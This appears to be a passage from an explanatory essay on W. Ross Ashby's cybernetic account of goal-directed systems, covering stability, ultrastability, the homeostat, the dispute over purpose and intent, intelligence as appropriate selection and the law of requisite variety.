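# Ashby's goal-directed systems and the attribution of purpose and intent to physical systems

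## What the question is and the ideas it needs

A goal-directed system is one that tends to reach or keep some state despite disturbances. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early figure in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued that a machine obeying only physical law can be such a system. He thought it could adapt to disturbances nobody had foreseen, and even count as intelligent, with no part controlling the rest. Philosophers and biologists disagree about whether such a system has a purpose or an observer only describes it as if it had one.

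Three examples from Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952) show the difficulty of attributing purpose to physical systems. When a pendulum is pushed to either side, a force develops that moves it back towards the centre. Ashby remarks that a medieval scientist would have said the pendulum seeks the centre. A thermostat does much the same for the temperature of a bath, increasing the heating when the water cools and reducing it when the water gets too hot. In the third example, a grown cat by a fire sits where the heat is moderate, moves nearer as the fire burns low, and jumps away if a hot coal falls out. A kitten meeting a fire for the first time may instead sniff at it, stalk it or walk almost into it.

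The pendulum, the bath and the cat all return to a state after a push. Most people would probably say that the cat has a purpose and the pendulum has none, and would hesitate over the thermostat. That ranking is easier to produce than to justify. *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior* quotes a test that William James offered in 1890. He held that the mark of mind is the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means to them, and that sticks and stones lack it because they move only when something pushes them. The pendulum fails this test because it has only one way back, which gravity supplies. The cat passes because it can creep closer, retreat or leave the room. But someone might credit the thermostat with a purpose because an engineer built it to do a job, and deny that the cat's behaviour has a purpose in that sense. Others might distinguish the cat because it learned where to sit,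 or because it gets burned if it sits in the wrong place, while a thermostat in a cold bath comes to no harm. These criteria sort the three cases differently, and much of the argument over purpose is about which of them to use.

### How a thermostat works

In a gas thermostat of the kind Ashby describes, a capsule sits in the water bath and swells as the water warms. The swelling moves a lever that partly closes a gas tap, so the flame shrinks and the water cools. If the water gets too cold, every step runs the other way.

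A variable is a measurable quantity that has a definite value at every instant. Ashby's test was whether a pointer on a dial could show it. The water temperature, the diameter of the capsule and the rate of gas flow are all variables. A real object has countless others, including the age of its metal and the shine of its surface, so an investigator has to pick some and ignore the rest. Ashby used the word "system" for the list the investigator picks, not for the object itself. The distinction matters because nobody can say whether an object like a balanced card is stable without specifying the variable. A square card balanced on one edge is unstable if someone pushes it at right angles to the edge but stable, at least in theory, if they push it along the edge.

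The state of a system is the set of values its variables have at one moment. An equilibrium is a state that the system stays in unless disturbed. A disturbance is any change that pushes the system away from the state it tends towards, such as a jug of cold water poured into the bath. Equilibria differ in how the system responds to a disturbance. A cube resting on its face settles back after a small tilt (stable), a cone balanced on its point falls over (unstable), and a ball on a flat table stays wherever the push leaves it (neutral). A system that is stable in Ashby's sense can keep moving, as long as it stays within limits. If a disturbance takes a thermostat set at 37°C up to 40°C, an engineer can predict that the temperature will stay between limits of perhaps 36°C and 40°C, and many thermostats go on oscillating slightly indefinitely.

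The thermostat achieves this by negative feedback, an arrangement in which the gap between the actual state and a reference state drives action that reduces the gap. If the fitter installs one component backwards, the same loop enlarges every deviation, and the temperature moves further from the reference until it reaches a physical limit, such as the melting point of the solder. *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (Bechtel and Bich, 2024) traces the technique to a water clock that Ktesibios designed in Alexandria in the second century BCE, in which a float opened a valve when the water level fell and closed it when the level recovered.

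Engineers call the reference value the set point. The physiologist Harold Hammel applied the idea to body temperature in 1965, with an equation that Bechtel and Bich reproduce:

R − R₀ = α(T − T_set)

Here R is the body's metabolic rate, R₀ is its resting rate, T is the measured temperature and T_set is the set point. The constant α determines how strongly the body responds. It has to be negative for heat production, so that a temperature below the set point raises heat output. The extra heat then changes T, which closes the feedback loop.

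For small swings, the force on a pendulum bob of mass m on a string of length L is −(mg/L)x, where x is the bob's displacement from the centre and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Like the thermostat's response, this force is proportional to a gap and opposes it. The form of the equation therefore cannot explain why anyone would attribute a goal to the thermostat but not to the pendulum. The two do differ physically, because the pendulum returns using the energy that the push gave it, whereas the thermostat draws on a gas supply and the gap only controls how much gas flows. Whether a difference of that sort has anything to do with purpose is disputed.

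A central controller is a single part that registers the state of the whole, compares it with a goal and directs the other parts. An electronic room thermostat comes close to being one, since a small box on the wall measures the air temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the boiler. It is less clear that living bodies have one. The physiologist Hammel treated the preoptic area, a region of the brain's hypothalamus, as the body's thermostat. Romanovsky, also a physiologist, has argued that thermoregulation works as a "federation of independent thermoeffector loops" and that the preoptic area does not compare the temperature with a set point. He would replace the term "set point" with "balance point". If he is right, the human body stays near 37°C without any part of it storing that value.

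### Goal-directedness, purpose and intent

A system is goal-directed if its behaviour tends to bring it to a state, or keep it there, despite disturbances. Purpose is the end that the behaviour is for. Intent is stronger still, because it requires the system to represent an outcome, be committed to it, and act in order to bring it about.

The first two do not always coincide. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright. Freshwater plankton rise and sink over the course of the day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant. An experimenter with lamps can show that they follow light, but the benefit comes from something else that varies with the light. Wright thought it was a steady oxygen supply; Okasha thinks it more likely that the plankton avoid predators. On either account, the state that the behaviour tracks differs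 from the end that it serves. Okasha also points out that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is, because antlers do not carry out any activity that could have one.

Intent involves much more than goal-directedness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) separates three forms of it: intending to do something later, acting with a further intention, and doing something intentionally. The first is the hardest to find in a machine, because it may not yet show in behaviour. A person can intend to write a book review before opening the book. Intending is also more than having a strong desire, because it involves commitment, as Michael Bratman and others stress. Someone who has decided on an action is no longer merely inclined towards it. A thermostat keeps a bath at 37°C, and the position of its dial might count as a representation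 of 37°C in some thin sense, but the owner chose 37 over 35, not any part of the thermostat. A system can therefore be goal-directed and have no intent, and the thermostat is the standard example. It is much less clear whether the cat has intent.

Authors use these words inconsistently, which causes some confusion. The biologist Ernst Mayr reserved "purposive" for behaviour in which the animal has a mental representation of its goal, which is close to what intent means here. Researchers on animal cognition often use "goal-directed" for that same narrow class. As Okasha notes, an insect flying towards a light is goal-directed by Mayr's standard, but these researchers treat it as a textbook example of behaviour that is not goal-directed.

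### The dispute over mechanism and ends

The dispute about purpose in living things was already old when Ashby wrote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), mechanists in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tried to describe organisms in purely mechanical terms, while vitalists replied that physical properties alone could not explain how living things are organised towards ends. The vitalists therefore posited special vital forces, and some still did so in the twentieth century.

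Ashby described the problem as a conflict between two bodies of evidence. Physiologists had found that the brain depends on chemical reactions and intact anatomical pathways, much as a machine depends on its parts. Psychologists had established that animals behave purposefully and learn. Some writers concluded that the two findings could not both be the whole truth. Among the most emphatic was the psychologist William McDougall, who in *An Introduction to Social Psychology* defended a psychology that treats active striving towards a goal as a basic category that "cannot be mechanistically explained". McDougall (1929) went further and argued that neither religion nor morals could survive without belief in causation by ends.

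Teleological explanation, or explanation by ends, seems to make a later event cause an earlier one. If swallows fly south in order to reach warmer country, the arrival that is meant to explain the flight comes after it. Sometimes the end never comes about. A salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched after that stream has dried up, and an arrival that never happens cannot cause anything. The problem is easily solved for human action, because a person intends to reach a place before setting out. The same answer works for a salmon or a thermostat only if something already present in it can play the role that intention plays in a person.

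Ashby refused to explain behaviour by the goal it serves. Throughout his book, he assumed that an animal or a machine acts as it does at a given moment because its physical and chemical nature at that moment allows no other action. He thought it would be circular to say that a cat moves because moving will benefit it later, because the book was meant to explain how behaviour comes to look purposeful. He accepted that such behaviour was real and wanted to know what sort of mechanism could produce it.

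Physiology had by then supplied a model in homeostasis, a word the American physiologist Walter Cannon coined in 1926 for the way coordinated reactions in the body keep its internal conditions fairly steady. He chose "homeo" (similar) over "homo" (same) because those conditions vary within limits. Blood glucose, for instance, normally lies between 70 and 130 milligrams per decilitre. Many later writers equated homeostasis with negative feedback around a set point, which Bechtel and Bich regard as a misreading of Cannon. But this narrower idea was the one that spread into engineering and philosophy, helped by a 1943 paper in which Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tied purposeful behaviour to negative feedback.

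### Ashby and the rival answers

Ashby (1903–1972) came to the subject in his spare time. He took a degree in zoology at Cambridge, trained in medicine in London and worked in a series of mental hospitals from 1930, first as a psychiatrist and later as a pathologist and researcher. His daughter Jill writes in *Biography* that in May 1928, while still a medical student, he began a private journal about the brain, unconnected with his daily work. He kept it up for the rest of his life. In March 1948 he completed the homeostat, a four-unit electrical device that changed its own settings until it became stable. In June 1959 he wrote in the journal that he had solved the problem he set himself on 7 May 1928, which was to find where the nervous system gets its power to form patterns.

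Others had said that machines might have purposes, but Ashby's name is attached to the question because he stated the mechanist case precisely enough to be attacked, and then built a machine to go with it. In his notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi names Herbert Simon, Stuart Kauffman and Robert May among those Ashby influenced, and judges *Design for a Brain* wrong in places but still well worth reading. Ashby was also careful to limit his claim. He wrote that goal-seeking behaviour occurs in stable systems "without introducing any metaphysical implications", which leaves open whether such behaviour is enough for purpose.

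There are four competing answers to the question of when a physical system has a purpose. Rosenblueth, Wiener, Bigelow and their followers find purpose in a pattern of behaviour that both machines and animals can show. Daniel Dennett and others hold that purpose depends on an observer, so that a system has purposes to the extent that someone can usefully predict or explain its behaviour by assuming it has them. Other philosophers and psychologists require an inner state that represents the goal and helps cause the behaviour. A fourth group attributes purpose only to things that maintain themselves, or that natural selection has shaped, and so have goals that no designer or observer gave them.

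## Ashby's account of goal-seeking: a whole system that keeps itself stable

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby asked why an animal's behaviour usually improves when it learns, if the animal is only a machine. In section 1/10 he lists the restrictions he placed on his answer. He would treat living matter as identical with all other matter, which ruled out any vital force. He would never explain an action by an advantage it brought later. He would use a psychological term only if he could show the thing it named in a non-living system, and the term would then mean only what that system showed. Before he could write that a cat seeks a goal, for example, he had to find a machine that does so too, and the phrase could mean no more for the cat than for the machine.

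Someone who thinks that a purpose requires a thought of the goal will object that this last rule excludes the thought before the inquiry starts. Ashby expected an objection of this kind. He granted that a person is more certain of their own awareness than of any other fact, but he left awareness out because nobody can demonstrate their experience to anyone else, and because learning seems possible without it. For example, a cyclist who wants to turn left must first turn the front wheel slightly to the right. Practised cyclists do this at every turn, many without knowing it. This shows that some learning needs no awareness of what was learned, but it doesn't show that purposes need no awareness, and Ashby did not claim that it did.

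Ashby counts any arbitrarily selected set of variables as a system (section 2/4), even the height of a tide and the price of tin, but he adds a test for which sets are worth studying. In one example, two pendulums swing independently, and a panel shows six readings: the angle and momentum of each pendulum, the brightness of the light falling on them, and the time. An experimenter who has never seen the pendulums tries different sets of readings, looking for those whose present values always determine their next values. Only three sets pass: the first pendulum's angle and momentum, the second pendulum's angle and momentum, and all four together. The brightness stays unpredictable whatever the experimenter combines it with. Ashby called a set that passes "absolute"; the more common term now is "state-determined". The observer can propose any set, but which sets pass depends on the pendulums.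 Ashby's systems therefore depend partly on the observer and partly on the thing observed, which matters for the dispute over whether purposes are in the system or only in the observer's view of it.

An animal on its own usually fails the same test. When a cyclist pulls the right handlebar back, the front wheel turns, the points where the tyres touch the road move to the right, and the rider starts to fall to the left. The balance organs in the ear respond to the fall, and nerve impulses make the muscles push the right hand forward. Nobody could predict what happens next from the rider's nerves alone or the bicycle alone. Ashby therefore treated organism and environment as two parts of one system, and he thought the line between them was partly a matter of convenience. For example, when a mechanic with an artificial arm repairs an engine, the arm can count as part of the man or as part of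 the machinery he is struggling with.

### Goal-seeking as stability

Ashby observed in section 4/14 that every stable system has a property that people have sometimes taken for intelligence. When the system is displaced and released, its next movement matches the displacement, so different disturbances produce different suitable responses. Even a pendulum does this, swinging back from either side, so the property is not limited to living things. Ashby concluded that one may describe the behaviour of any stable system as goal-seeking.

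With a thermostat, someone can also change the goal. Ashby printed a tracing in which an operator altered the control setting several times and the temperature of the bath followed it each time, as though the set temperature were a goal. Similarly, a radar-controlled searchlight uses pulses reflected from an aircraft to reduce the angle between its beam and the aircraft, so if the pilot swerves, the beam follows. His most elaborate case was an automatic anti-aircraft gun that receives radar echoes from both the target and its own bursting shells, and uses the error of each shot to correct the next. He thought that nobody could tell such a gun from one with a human crew by watching how it fired. Because engineers can arrange feedback to correct any deviation they like, he saw no limit to how complex a machine's goal-seeking could become.

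Ashby deliberately counted the pendulum as goal-seeking, though many philosophers consider this a reason to reject his whole definition (the equilibrium problem). Including it helped him argue that if the simplest case of goal-seeking is plainly mechanical, nobody can infer something beyond mechanism from goal-seeking alone.

In section 4/15, Ashby makes the claim he is most often cited for, that stability belongs to the whole system and not to any part of it. He counted six links in the gas thermostat, from the effect of warmth on the capsule round to the effect of the flame on the capsule, and the designer has to choose the direction of each. Each link either preserves the direction of a change or reverses it, and the loop opposes deviations only if the number of reversals is odd. Someone who knows five of the links therefore still can't tell whether the thermostat is stable. Reversing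 any one link makes a stable thermostat unstable, and reversing a second makes it stable again, so whether a link has the right direction depends on the other five.

The same holds when the parts are complete systems. Take two quantities, x and y, that each return to zero when left alone, and join them so that each pushes the other in its own direction:

dx/dt = −x + 2y
dy/dt = 2x − y

If x and y both start at 1, both rates of change are +1, and the pair moves away from zero faster and faster. Reversing one connection, so that dy/dt = −2x − y, makes any disturbance die away in a shrinking spiral. The two stable parts form an unstable whole in the first case and a stable whole in the second. Ashby added that two unstable systems can also combine into a stable one, and that holding one variable of a stable system fixed can make the rest unstable.

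If goal-seeking is stability, and stability belongs to the whole system rather than to any part, then no part needs to be doing the seeking. This is a strong argument against the assumption that a goal-directed system must contain a part that is in charge, but it proves less about where the goal comes from, since the thermostat's owner still chooses the temperature that all six links maintain.

### Adaptation and the essential variables

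A searchlight that follows aircraft gains nothing by it, so Ashby needed a definition of adaptation to get from goal-seeking to the behaviour of animals. Section 5/3 defines behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the animal's "essential variables" within physiological limits. These variables are closely tied to survival and to one another. Blood pressure is one of them, because a drop in a man's systolic pressure from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 will soon kill him. Hair length is not, because cutting his hair from four inches to one makes no difference to whether he lives. As an example of how the variables are linked, if a rat's pulse stops, its breathing soon stops as well and its body cools to the temperature of the room. Ashby rejected the more obvious definition, that an animal behaves adaptively if it responds correctly to a stimulus, because "correctly" would then mean whatever the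 experimenter thinks the animal ought to do.

The body regulates blood sugar in this way. When the concentration falls too low, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, the liver turns stored glycogen into glucose, and the animal gets hungry and eats. When it rises too high, the pancreas secretes more insulin, the liver, muscles and skin take glucose out of the blood, and the kidneys excrete some of it. Eating is part of this regulation just as the liver's work is, although it involves the animal's surroundings. Treating the two alike allowed Ashby to extend the definition to learned behaviour. A grown cat near a fire keeps the temperature of its skin within limits, but a kitten that stalks the fire, or sits so far away that it stays cold, does not. On this account, adapted behaviour is the behaviour of a stable system whose region of stability is the range in which the animal can live.

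Ashby even used McDougall's favourite evidence to support his own account. McDougall, who held that striving defies mechanical explanation, had contrasted a billiard ball with a guinea pig taken from its hole. The ball rolls wherever someone pushes it, while the guinea pig runs back towards its hole, goes round or over anything in the way, and persists until it arrives or is exhausted. Ashby quoted the passage and remarked that McDougall could hardly have chosen a clearer example of stability. Ashby was right about the behaviour, but McDougall thought that something lay behind it, and a better description of the behaviour would not have changed his mind.

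Section 5/14 deals with getting round obstacles, which seems the hardest part to match with a pendulum. Suppose a system has two variables and a metal bar blocks the direct way back to its resting state. The first variable overshoots its resting value, the second changes until the way is clear, and then the first returns. An observer who took the machine to be alive might credit the first variable with foresight, but the shape of the parts allowed no other route. Ashby thought it reasonable to say both that the system blindly obeys the laws of its nature and that it shows "a rudimentary skill" in getting back despite obstacles. This passage is why writers who disagree about purpose can all claim him. They can cite the skill if they find purpose in behaviour, or the two descriptions if they think purpose depends on the observer.

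The definition is hard to apply to some human behaviour. Ashby argued that a house and even a car help keep a person's essential variables within narrower limits, since the roof keeps the skin dry and the springs reduce the stress on bones. But he asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes, admitted that the question was not easily answered, and said that he was dealing mainly with simpler creatures. He also set aside behaviour that preserves the species, which is a large exclusion for a biologist.

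The other problem is with the word "essential". Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, asks how an essential variable can go out of bounds without killing the animal, and in what sense it was essential if the animal survives. Ashby's partial answer was that the variable has to trigger a change of behaviour before it reaches the value that kills, as pain normally comes before serious injury. He described a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. As a small child she had fractured an arm without complaint, and her mother had several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against a hot stove. Her limits for survival were the same as anyone else's, but she lacked the pain that should have made her react before she reached them. This explains how an animal can react in time, but it doesn't address what Di Paolo sees as the source of the difficulty, which is that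 Ashby equated being adapted with staying alive.

### Ultrastability

A kitten starts with the wrong reactions and ends up with the right ones, but a wrongly assembled thermostat stays wrong. Ashby asked what sort of thermostat could be assembled at random and then rearrange its own parts until it kept the temperature steady. His answer was the ultrastable system, which changes its internal settings whenever a variable passes a limit and stops changing them once it is stable.

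The explanation in sections 8/4 to 8/7 uses the ideas of a field and a step-function. A field is the set of paths that a system's main variables would follow from every possible starting state while the system's settings stay fixed. A step-function is a variable that stays constant for a time, jumps to a new value and stays there, as the resistance of a fuse does when the fuse blows. The states at which it jumps are its critical states. In an ultrastable system the settings are step-functions, and there are so many that new values never run out in practice.

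The process can be shown on a map where a point's position gives the values of two main variables and critical states form a ring around the safe region. The point starts inside the ring. Under the first field, its path leads outward to the ring, where a setting jumps and produces a new field. The second field also carries the point into the ring, and another setting jumps. The third field has a stable resting state, but the path from the point's current position still leads outward, so this field is replaced too. Under the fourth field, the point moves inward to a resting state and stops. Because it meets no more critical states, the settings stay as they are.

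Stable fields remain because, unlike unstable ones, they don't carry the system to a state where the field changes. Nothing in this process compares the four fields or works out which is best. Ashby compared it to natural selection, in which nothing has to prefer the successful organisms because organisms that die can't breed. He noted that his rule was not rigorously true, since a field with a bizarre shape may survive without being properly stable. Later in the book, he argued that small random disturbances tend to eliminate such fields.

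Di Paolo describes the arrangement as double feedback. One loop runs continuously between the animal's movements and its surroundings, as in a thermostat. The second runs from the essential variables to the settings of the first loop, and it acts only when those variables go outside their limits.

Ashby argued in section 9/4 that organisms must work in this way. Suppose that a drug slows a frog's heart in every test on one day and speeds it up in every test on the next. Something must have changed overnight but stayed constant through each day, since the results did not vary within either day. So the frog, or something acting on it, contains a variable that behaved as a step-function. To reach ultrastability, Ashby also assumed that the animal adapts by trial and error, making new trials only while something irritates it and stopping at the first that brings relief. The first part of the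 argument is hard to fault for a determinate system. The second part assumes most of its conclusion, because an animal that tries things at random until the irritation stops already nearly fits the description of an ultrastable system.

The biological evidence was suggestive but thin. Ashby's best case came from the zoologist Herbert Jennings, who released a cloud of carmine particles onto *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives attached inside a tube. The animal first bent to one side. When the particles kept coming, it reversed the beating of its cilia, then contracted into the tube, and finally broke loose and swam away. It kept changing its reaction until one ended the irritation. But *Stentor* usually went through the reactions in the same order, mildest first, which looks more like an inherited routine than a random search. Ashby also conceded that direct evidence of step-functions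 in living organisms was "almost entirely lacking", and added that nobody he knew of had looked for them systematically.

### The homeostat

Ashby had better evidence that such a process could work, because he had built a machine that did it, the homeostat. According to the British Library (2016), he had conceived of a machine that would reproduce the brain's adaptive behaviour by 1936. The University of Illinois Archives trace the homeostat to a 1946 entry in his journal about an "isomorphism making machine".

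The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Its main variables are the four angles by which the magnets deviate from their central positions. In front of each magnet is a trough of water with an electrode at either end. A wire on the magnet dips into the water and picks up a voltage that depends on the magnet's position. That voltage controls a valve (vacuum tube), whose output current is proportional to the deviation. Each unit sends its current to the other three and can also feed it back to itself. The incoming currents pass through coils around the unit's magnet and turn it. This changes the unit's output, which then moves the other magnets.

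With enough friction in the water, the behaviour comes close to a simple equation for each magnet:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + aᵢ₃x₃ + aᵢ₄x₄

Here xᵢ is the deviation of magnet i, and a coefficient such as a₁₂ is the strength and direction of magnet 2's effect on magnet 1. A single unit acting only on itself obeys dx/dt = ax, so it returns to the centre if a is negative and moves away from it if a is positive. The stability of all four units together depends on the combination of all sixteen coefficients, which is an electrical example of the point about wholes in section 4/15.

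Without its stepping switches, the machine would be a complicated thermostat, stable with some coefficients and unstable with others. The switch in each unit makes the machine ultrastable because it can take over control of the incoming currents. Each of the four switches has 25 positions, which gives 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the component values from a published table of random numbers so that he could not choose combinations he knew would work. When a magnet swings out to about 45 degrees, a relay closes and that unit's switch moves to a new position every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back within the limit. Each relay responds only to its own magnet, and no component registers the state of all four.

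In the simplest trial, Ashby used one unit acting on itself. When he pushed the magnet aside, it returned. He then reversed the connection, so that the current enlarged a deviation instead of opposing it, and the magnet ran past its limit. The switch moved once, to a setting that happened to be stable. When he reversed the connection again, three settings in a row failed before the fourth brought the magnet back to the centre.

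Ashby used two units to show that the switch could compensate for a change he made. He controlled the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand and left the effect of unit 2 on unit 1 to the switch. After he reversed the first effect, the switch settled on a position that reversed the second. An upward movement of magnet 2 had previously moved magnet 1 up, but now it moved magnet 1 down. Two reversals in a loop cancel each other, so the pair was stable again.

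The design provided for these disturbances, but Ashby also wanted to try complications that he had not thought of until the machine was finished. In one test, with three units running, he joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could only move together. This constraint made the system unstable, and the switches moved until they reached settings under which it was stable with the fibre in place. When he lifted the fibre away, the system became unstable again, because the new settings had depended on the constraint. Ashby wrote, using quotation marks, that they "took notice of" the fibre. The switches stop only at settings that are stable in combination with everything else true of the machine at that moment, whether or not its builder knew about it. This is probably the most impressive thing the homeostat did, since an engineer designing an ordinary regulator would have had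 to plan for the fibre.

Unlike an ordinary regulator, such as a standard automatic pilot, the homeostat can also correct its own way of correcting errors. A standard automatic pilot keeps an aeroplane level by moving the ailerons against any roll. If a mechanic connects the ailerons backwards, the pilot increases every roll until the plane crashes. Ashby argued that a homeostat in the same position, with a gyroscope added, would make the same mistake only until the roll reached its limit. Its settings would then change until a set came up that levelled the plane. Ashby never tested this in flight, and the search could be dangerous for anyone aboard.

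Ashby also used the machine to imitate training. Using three units, he wanted magnet 2 to move the opposite way whenever he moved magnet 1. If it moved the same way, he forced magnet 3 past its limit as punishment, which set the switches going. He had to do this in each of the first two tests. In the third, magnet 2 moved the opposite way, and it kept doing so. An outsider can therefore decide which behaviour survives without knowing anything about the settings that produce it.

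An outsider can also change the goal by changing the machine's input. In an example from section 9/8, an ultrastable system keeps its incoming signal between 0 and 10, and the signal equals 5A − 20, where A is some outside quantity. The signal is in range only while A lies between 4 and 6, so the system will settle on behaviour that holds A near 5. If the rule is changed to 5A + 5, the same machinery will hold A near 0. For Ashby, this explained how an animal can seek food at one time and a mate at another, since a hormone could have the same effect as changing the rule. This outside control also leads some critics to say that the homeostat has nothing at stake, because Ashby chose its limits and nothing happens to it if its magnets stay at 45 degrees for good.

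A system can keep itself stable in this way without magnets and water. In a letter to Alan Turing, summarised in the Archives Hub catalogue, Ashby compared his machine with the ACE, the computer Turing had designed, and thought that the ACE could imitate it. Much later, Di Paolo tried the principle in robots that steer towards light. He treated the activity of each artificial neuron as an essential variable, and let a neuron's connections change only when its activity rose too high or fell too low. The robots evolved under selection only for steering normally and keeping their internal activity steady. When he swapped a robot's left and right sensors, it lost its way and its connections began to change, and in time it steered towards the light again. This is harder than centring a magnet, but evolution had already tied the robots' internal steadiness to finding the light. According to Di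 Paolo, few other researchers had built ultrastable robots by 2006.

### Why a large homeostat would fail

Ashby wanted to copy the brain, so he did not mind if the homeostat failed where animals fail. It can't cope with disaster that comes without warning, for example, but neither can a mouse in a well-made trap. He did worry that the homeostat does not improve gradually. It had no success in three trials and complete success in the fourth, while a puppy grows steadier on its legs day by day. He also worried that it loses earlier adaptations. If it adapts to one environment, then to a second, and then returns to the first, it generally has to start again.

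The most serious problem was the time a large version would need. Suppose a system has 1,000 parts, each with an even chance of settling in any one trial. If the system is stable only when all of them settle in the same trial, the chance of success per trial is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so it will need about 10³⁰¹ trials on average. At one trial a second, Ashby calculated, that would take about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. Now suppose that a part which has settled stays settled, and that the parts take turns. Each part needs two trials on average, so the whole system needs 2,000, or about 33 minutes. (The book prints 8 minutes, but Ashby's own formula gives 33.) If all the parts try at once and each stops when it succeeds, about eleven rounds will usually be enough. Each part has the same odds in all three cases, and the last two are so much faster because parts that have settled stay settled.

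Crystals form by the second method. Even the smallest visible crystal contains billions of molecules, and it would never appear if all of them had to fall into place at the same time. But a molecule in the right position can join a crystal that has started forming, regardless of what the others in the solution are doing.

A thousand separate parts would adapt quickly, but they would make a poor brain because they could never coordinate, and Ashby wanted to explain coordination. He needed parts that are independent at some times and connected at others, so he built the system from variables that stay constant much of the time and become active only under certain conditions, like a nerve cell that fires only when its input passes a threshold. When all the variables linking two parts stay constant, the parts stop affecting each other, even if they are still physically connected. Ashby called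 these constant variables a wall of constancies. When they become active again, the parts rejoin. He used the term multistable for a system of many ultrastable subsystems joined in this way.

Learning to drive has this structure. A beginner can practise steering on an empty, level road while ignoring the gears, and can learn the gears with the car standing still. In traffic the two skills interact, and a clumsy gear change sends the car towards the pavement. Later the driver can change gear without disturbing the steering. Ashby noted in section 11/8 that adaptation requires unrelated activities to become independent as much as it requires related ones to work together.

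The saving in time can be very large. Ashby argued that if only k variables out of N are active on average, the system is about as hard to stabilise as one with k variables. If the 1,000 parts in the earlier example work in groups of ten that keep their successes, each group needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, trials on average. A hundred groups taking turns need about 102,000 trials, which is a little over a day at one trial a second. Nothing has to steer the system into settling piece by piece. With the same odds, a set of four variables settles about once in 16 trials and a set of eight about once in 256, so the smaller sets will usually have settled, and stayed settled, long before the larger one comes up by chance.

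Ashby demonstrated this only on a small scale, with two subsystems sharing a third, although he was trying to account for ten thousand million nerve cells. He connected three units and placed bars in two of the troughs, so that the first magnet interacted with the second when it was above the centre line and with the third when it was below. The first unit's switch moved through settings that worked with only one of the other two units, and stopped at the first setting that worked with both.

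With so many cells, and reactions scattered at random among them, each new piece of learning is liable to change settings that an older one relies on. Ashby acknowledged this and pointed out that people have the same trouble. In an experiment by the psychologists Müller and Pilzecker, subjects who rested for half an hour after a lesson recalled 56 per cent of it, and those who spent the half hour learning something else recalled 26 per cent. Still, people do not fall into chaos as they learn, and Ashby had to explain why a multistable system would not. He admitted in section 18/6 that he had no rigorous proof, but he compared ultrastability to natural selection, which has coordinated many reflexes and chemical cycles by removing whatever combines badly and replacing it at random. Ultrastability does much the same to the settings of a brain.

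Natural selection has had geological time to work, far longer than an individual has to adapt. Ashby replied that an individual still gets a great many chances. An adult who puts the cap on a fountain pen without touching the nib has previously put fingers into cups, buttons through buttonholes, keys into locks and corks into bottles, many thousands of times in all, and every failure was a chance for a bad setting to change. He therefore thought it "not impossible" that ultrastability could account for adaptation as complex as a human being's.

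## Ashby's account of intelligence: selecting the right response

Stability explains how a system can seek a goal, but it does not distinguish a pendulum from a chess master. Ashby used selection to compare them. In *What is an intelligent machine?*, a talk he gave to a computing conference in 1961, he divided the brain's processes into those that seek a goal and those that do not. He placed the brain's unusual chemistry in the second group and called it neither intelligent nor stupid. Goal-seeking processes are intelligent to the extent that they show "appropriate selection", which means picking one of the few possible actions that serve the goal. To judge a chess player, an observer can ignore any boasting and check whether the player chooses from the small set of legal moves that bring a win nearer.

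Selection in this sense can be measured in bits. Picking one of two equally likely options takes one bit, and each doubling of the options adds another, so picking one from 1,024 takes ten bits.

Ashby postulated that a system can select appropriately, to a degree better than chance, only as a consequence of information it has received. If this were false, an examination candidate could start writing the right answer before seeing the question, and a householder could submit an accurate insurance claim for a fire that had not yet started. Ashby argued that anyone who exempts the human brain from the postulate is crediting it with magic and ought to produce an actual case. On this view, people and machines are subject to the same limit, and engineers can make a machine as intelligent as they like if they get enough information into it.

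Ashby argued that people often seem to get right answers from very little information because we count only what they received most recently. A mathematician who solves a problem in solid geometry has already spent a childhood moving about in three dimensions and years in school, and his brain evolved in three-dimensional space. Ashby called this preprogramming. A ten-year-old learning chess grasps what rows, columns and diagonals are from the flick of a finger, whereas a programmer has to spell out the whole geometry of the board for a computer.

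Ashby was equally unimpressed by genius. If 1,024 people each predict ten tosses of a coin, one of them on average will get all ten right, and it would be silly to look for special powers in that person. Other geniuses work harder. Gauss told a friend that for four years he had hardly let a week pass without another attempt on one theorem, and Ashby counted those failures as information Gauss had worked to obtain.

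### The law of requisite variety

The postulate gives no amounts, but Ashby had already derived a numerical limit in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He imagined a game between players D and R. D chooses a row of a table, then R sees D's choice and chooses a column. The entry where they cross is the outcome. D's moves stand for disturbances that threaten an organism or machine, R's moves for the regulator's responses, and the outcomes for values of the variable that has to stay steady. R does well if only a few different outcomes occur over many rounds, and perfectly if only one does.

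| Disturbance | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

In this table the outcome is the sum of the two moves, so no number occurs twice in the same column. A number can therefore be the outcome for at most three disturbances, one for each column. Since there are nine disturbances, R's responses must produce at least three different numbers. In general, with r disturbances and c responses, the number of different outcomes cannot fall below r/c.

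R can reach that minimum here. Meeting disturbances 1, 2 and 3 with responses 3, 2 and 1 gives outcome 4 each time, and the same pattern gives 7 for the next three disturbances and 10 for the last three. Not every table allows this. In Ashby's own example, which also has nine disturbances and three responses, R cannot get below five outcomes. One disturbance leads to the same outcome whatever R does, and the possible outcomes for another appear in no other row. Those two rows need one outcome each, and two more outcomes could cover only six of the remaining seven rows.

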